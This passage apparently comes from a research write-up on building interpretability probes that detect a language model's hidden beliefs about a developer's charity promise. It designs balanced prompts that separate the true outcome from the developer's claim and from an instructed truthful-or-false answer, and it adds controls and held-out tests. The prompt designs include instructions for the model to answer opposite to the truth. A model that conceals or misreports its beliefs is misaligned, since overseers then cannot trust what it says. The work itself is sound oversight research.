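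All independent checks share a difficulty that Cooney and colleagues call circular. To show that a model secretly believes something, researchers need a setting that reveals the belief, so they can label only cases that some method can already detect. A probe validated on those cases may do worse on beliefs that never appear in the model's reasoning or behaviour.

### Fitting and control conditions for the promise

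A probe for the $10,000 promise needs training prompts in which three labels vary independently: whether the payment will happen, what the developer asserts, and what answer the model should give. Suppose a trustee automatically pays the charity if an account has enough money left after earlier debts are paid, whatever the developer wants.

| Label | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the payment will happen | The account covers it | Earlier debts use up the account |
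| What the developer asserts | The charity will get the money | The charity will not get the money |
| What answer the model should give | The truth about the payment | The opposite of the truth |

Combining these gives eight kinds of prompt. With equal numbers of each, any two of the labels agree in exactly half the prompts, so a probe that tracked the developer's assertion or the prescribed answer would predict the payment no better than chance. The instruction about how to answer has to come early, and the probe should read the same final sentence in every prompt, such as "The charity will receive $10,000".

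The prompt should never state outright whether the payment will happen. If the account holds $40,000 and the debts come to $15,000, the charity gets its money, and swapping the two figures reverses the outcome while leaving the words the same. Half the prompts should mention the debts first, so that "the first number is larger" does not predict payment. This blocks the shortcut that appeared with the queues. The code for "yes" and "no" should change from prompt to prompt, as in Jayabahu's game.

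For comparison, the researcher would fit a second probe only on prompts where the developer is right and the model should answer truthfully. It needs the same number of examples as the main probe, so that extra data can't explain a better result. The researcher should report results for both probes, frozen and refitted. Each kind of prompt should also include claims known to be true and claims known to be false, to show how far the readings shift overall.

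The labels describe what a careful reader would conclude, but the model might not have reached the same conclusion. Before fitting a probe, the researcher should check the model's beliefs another way, such as by letting it choose between a small donation already made and the larger one that depends on the trustee. If the model fails this check, a poor probe reading is only weak evidence that the probe is faulty. The results should still include the prompts where the model fails, because discarding them would leave only the beliefs that are easiest to detect.

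With the trustee, the answer can be calculated, but the original promise depends on good faith. The decisive test therefore uses prompts that were not in the probe's training data and whose only evidence is a developer's record of kept or broken promises. It checks whether the probe's readings still follow that evidence.
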